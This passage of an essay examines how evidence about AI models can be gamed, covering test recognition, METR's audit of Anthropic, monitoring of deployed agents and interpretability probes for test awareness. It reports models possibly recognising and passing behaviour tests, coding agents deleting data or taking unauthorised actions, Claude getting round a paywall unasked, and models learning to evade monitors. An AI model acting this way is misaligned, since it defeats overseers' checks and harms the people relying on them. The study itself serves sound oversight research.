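That gap probably won't last. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own persona for the Finnish test, possibly with help from published descriptions of earlier ones. Hutchens had to collect transcripts of past Loebner contests to learn what gave programs away, but a language model's training data may contain the same kind of information. Every published study of how judges decide adds to it.

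For behaviour tests, the gap between recognising a test and working out how to pass it may already be small. It is usually obvious that a model shouldn't blackmail an engineer, whereas it is hard to guess what a stranger expects a human to sound like. Developers have also trained their models to identify the behaviour they want. Passing would be harder if the model couldn't tell which of its actions the evaluators were checking. For example, they could give it a long programming task and check only whether it admitted that a file was missing.

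### Auditors inside the company

Evaluators can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on how a model acts in a test. For example, a company can let outsiders examine its internal records and question its staff. METR did this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

The answer mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for it. According to Cotra's summary of the policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI's contribution is a plausible cause.

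METR's staff studied how much Anthropic's AI research and development had accelerated from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times the old rate wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and they confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

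METR disagreed with what Anthropic had told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report with METR's own figures.

| Source | Estimated speed of progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's private report, August | Just under 2, but plausibly above it |
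| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 |
| METR's assessment for October | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also believable |

The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its threshold by then. Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), also quotes METR as writing that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

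On 10 November, five days after METR published both documents, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

METR (2026) had already disagreed with Anthropic in May, when it found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other things, METR criticised the report's reliance on a small staff survey with loosely worded questions. An auditor that always agreed with the company would provide much weaker evidence.

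### What the public could check

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could still say where redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

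The remaining evidence is largely Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and it supports a much vaguer conclusion. In METR's main analysis, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable assumptions produced figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. To conclude "about twice as fast", readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of the hidden evidence, and METR itself thought they had to do so "much more than would be ideal". Cotra also works at METR, but she wasn't on the project and had to rely on the redacted version.

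The audit also had some of the problems of test scores, because the benchmarks in the index are increasingly saturated. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the second explanation is right, direct optimisation is making companies hard to compare.

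The access let METR see scores for models that Anthropic had not released, which outsiders could not have learned from public benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at public models could attribute the recent gains to a single jump, and that the internal models make this explanation untenable. However, METR saw only the internal models' records, and neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

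Such audits take a lot of work. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to study one question at one company. Anthropic had to provide staff time and show outsiders some of its most valuable secrets. The findings also go out of date quickly because models are improving so fast.

### How an audit becomes a target

A company can influence an audit in its favour without falsifying anything, by choosing the auditor, limiting the questions and deciding which records to hand over. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. This shows that Anthropic controlled the scope, though it doesn't show that the result would have been embarrassing.

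Auditors have incentives too. METR takes no payment from the companies, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. This gives it a reason to soften its criticism, but its public disagreement suggests that the pressure did not decide the result.

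Counting redactions would be a poor way to judge a company's openness, because a company could lower the count by showing its auditors less. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a smaller review of the same August report, was based only on the company's internal version. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of the review, and it removed nothing. METR saw much more in the later assessment, so there was much more to redact.

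Auditors' questions can also become predictable. In 2025 METR began giving companies an "assurance checklist", and METR (2025) reported that OpenAI's answers had made it more confident that its test results weren't misleading. The checklist is useful as long as the answers are honest and complete, but a company that knows the questions in advance can prepare for them. After its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR said that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review".

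*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance to show how far an audit relies on the company's word. The lowest matches the best practice of January 2026. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels aren't yet feasible. They also want auditors to choose their own measures, disclose financial ties and wait before moving to or from jobs in the industry. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, and would presumably benefit from more demand for audits, but their proposals would still remove some of the easier ways for a company to get the audit it wants.

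### Records from real use

A model has no test to recognise when customers use it, although it may mistake real work for one. Records of real use can therefore reveal behaviour that tests miss. Some of the real transcripts that Li and colleagues collected show coding agents deleting data or taking unauthorised actions. Bot Mutiny also summarises an Axios report that Claude got around a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia during an internal Anthropic project. Nobody had asked it to, and Anthropic confirmed the incident.

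OpenAI now checks for misaligned behaviour whenever GPT-6 Astra uses tools for outside customers. OpenAI says this takes significant computing power and that Astra's behaviour is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Forkast adds that monitoring actions alone works better for Astra than it did for Sol, even though Astra's reasoning is harder to follow.

A clean record is only as reliable as the monitoring that produced it. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this.

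Even a perfect monitor can't rule out rare failures. If it finds no serious incidents in a million independent sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about three per million, at the 95% confidence level. With 100 million sessions a day, that would be about 300 incidents. If the monitor catches only half of all incidents, the upper limit doubles to about six per million. Monitoring real use also reveals a serious failure only after it has happened to someone, which is why developers test models before release.

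Incident counts can become targets, as police clearance rates did in Campbell's account. An AI company could improve its record by defining incidents more narrowly. Developers could also train a model to avoid whatever the monitor flags. The monitor would then serve as a reward model, and the model might learn to behave better or merely to misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

### Looking inside the model

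A model's internal workings can reveal a distinction that it never mentions. Heidari and colleagues looked for test awareness in six models whose internals are open to anyone:

1. They took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study by Hua and colleagues. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator.
2. At each layer of the model, they compared the numbers that it computed for the two prompts and averaged the differences. This gave them a direction running from "evaluator" to "real user".
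3. They scored new prompts by how far they lay along this direction.
4. They checked whether the scores separated real conversations from questions taken from an honesty test.

At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 for all six models. Picking the best of many layers inflates the score, though a control with random directions suggested that the signal was genuine. Real conversations and honesty tests also differ in subject and style, so the direction may partly reflect those differences.

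The models rarely mentioned a test. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 responses from each model, and a language model acting as judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The internal score hardly predicted which prompts would lead to such a remark. But the researchers could make these remarks more common by pushing four of the models towards the "evaluator" side. This links the internal signal to what the models write, though the experiment didn't test whether the models also behaved more safely.

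Heidari and colleagues had versions from different stages of training for two models. In both, the distinction was present before the developers trained the model to act as an assistant, and it grew clearer with that training. A developer therefore can't assume that leaving test-like examples out of the later stages would keep a model from recognising tests.

This kind of evidence requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial systems. It also depends on choices that are easy to get wrong. In one model, the signal disappeared after the earliest layers when the researchers looked only at the last word of each prompt, but reappeared in the middle layers when they averaged over all the words. Strong pushes on another model's internals made it return empty answers, so trying to switch off test awareness can damage the model evaluators want to study.

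An internal signal is also a proxy. If a developer trained a model until this signal no longer separated tests from real use, the model might have stopped distinguishing them, or it might now represent the difference in a way that the researchers' method doesn't detect. Keeping some internal measurements out of training would help show which had happened, just as keeping some questions secret helps to check a benchmark score. But a developer that used those measurements to choose which of many versions to release would again be selecting partly for errors in the measurements.
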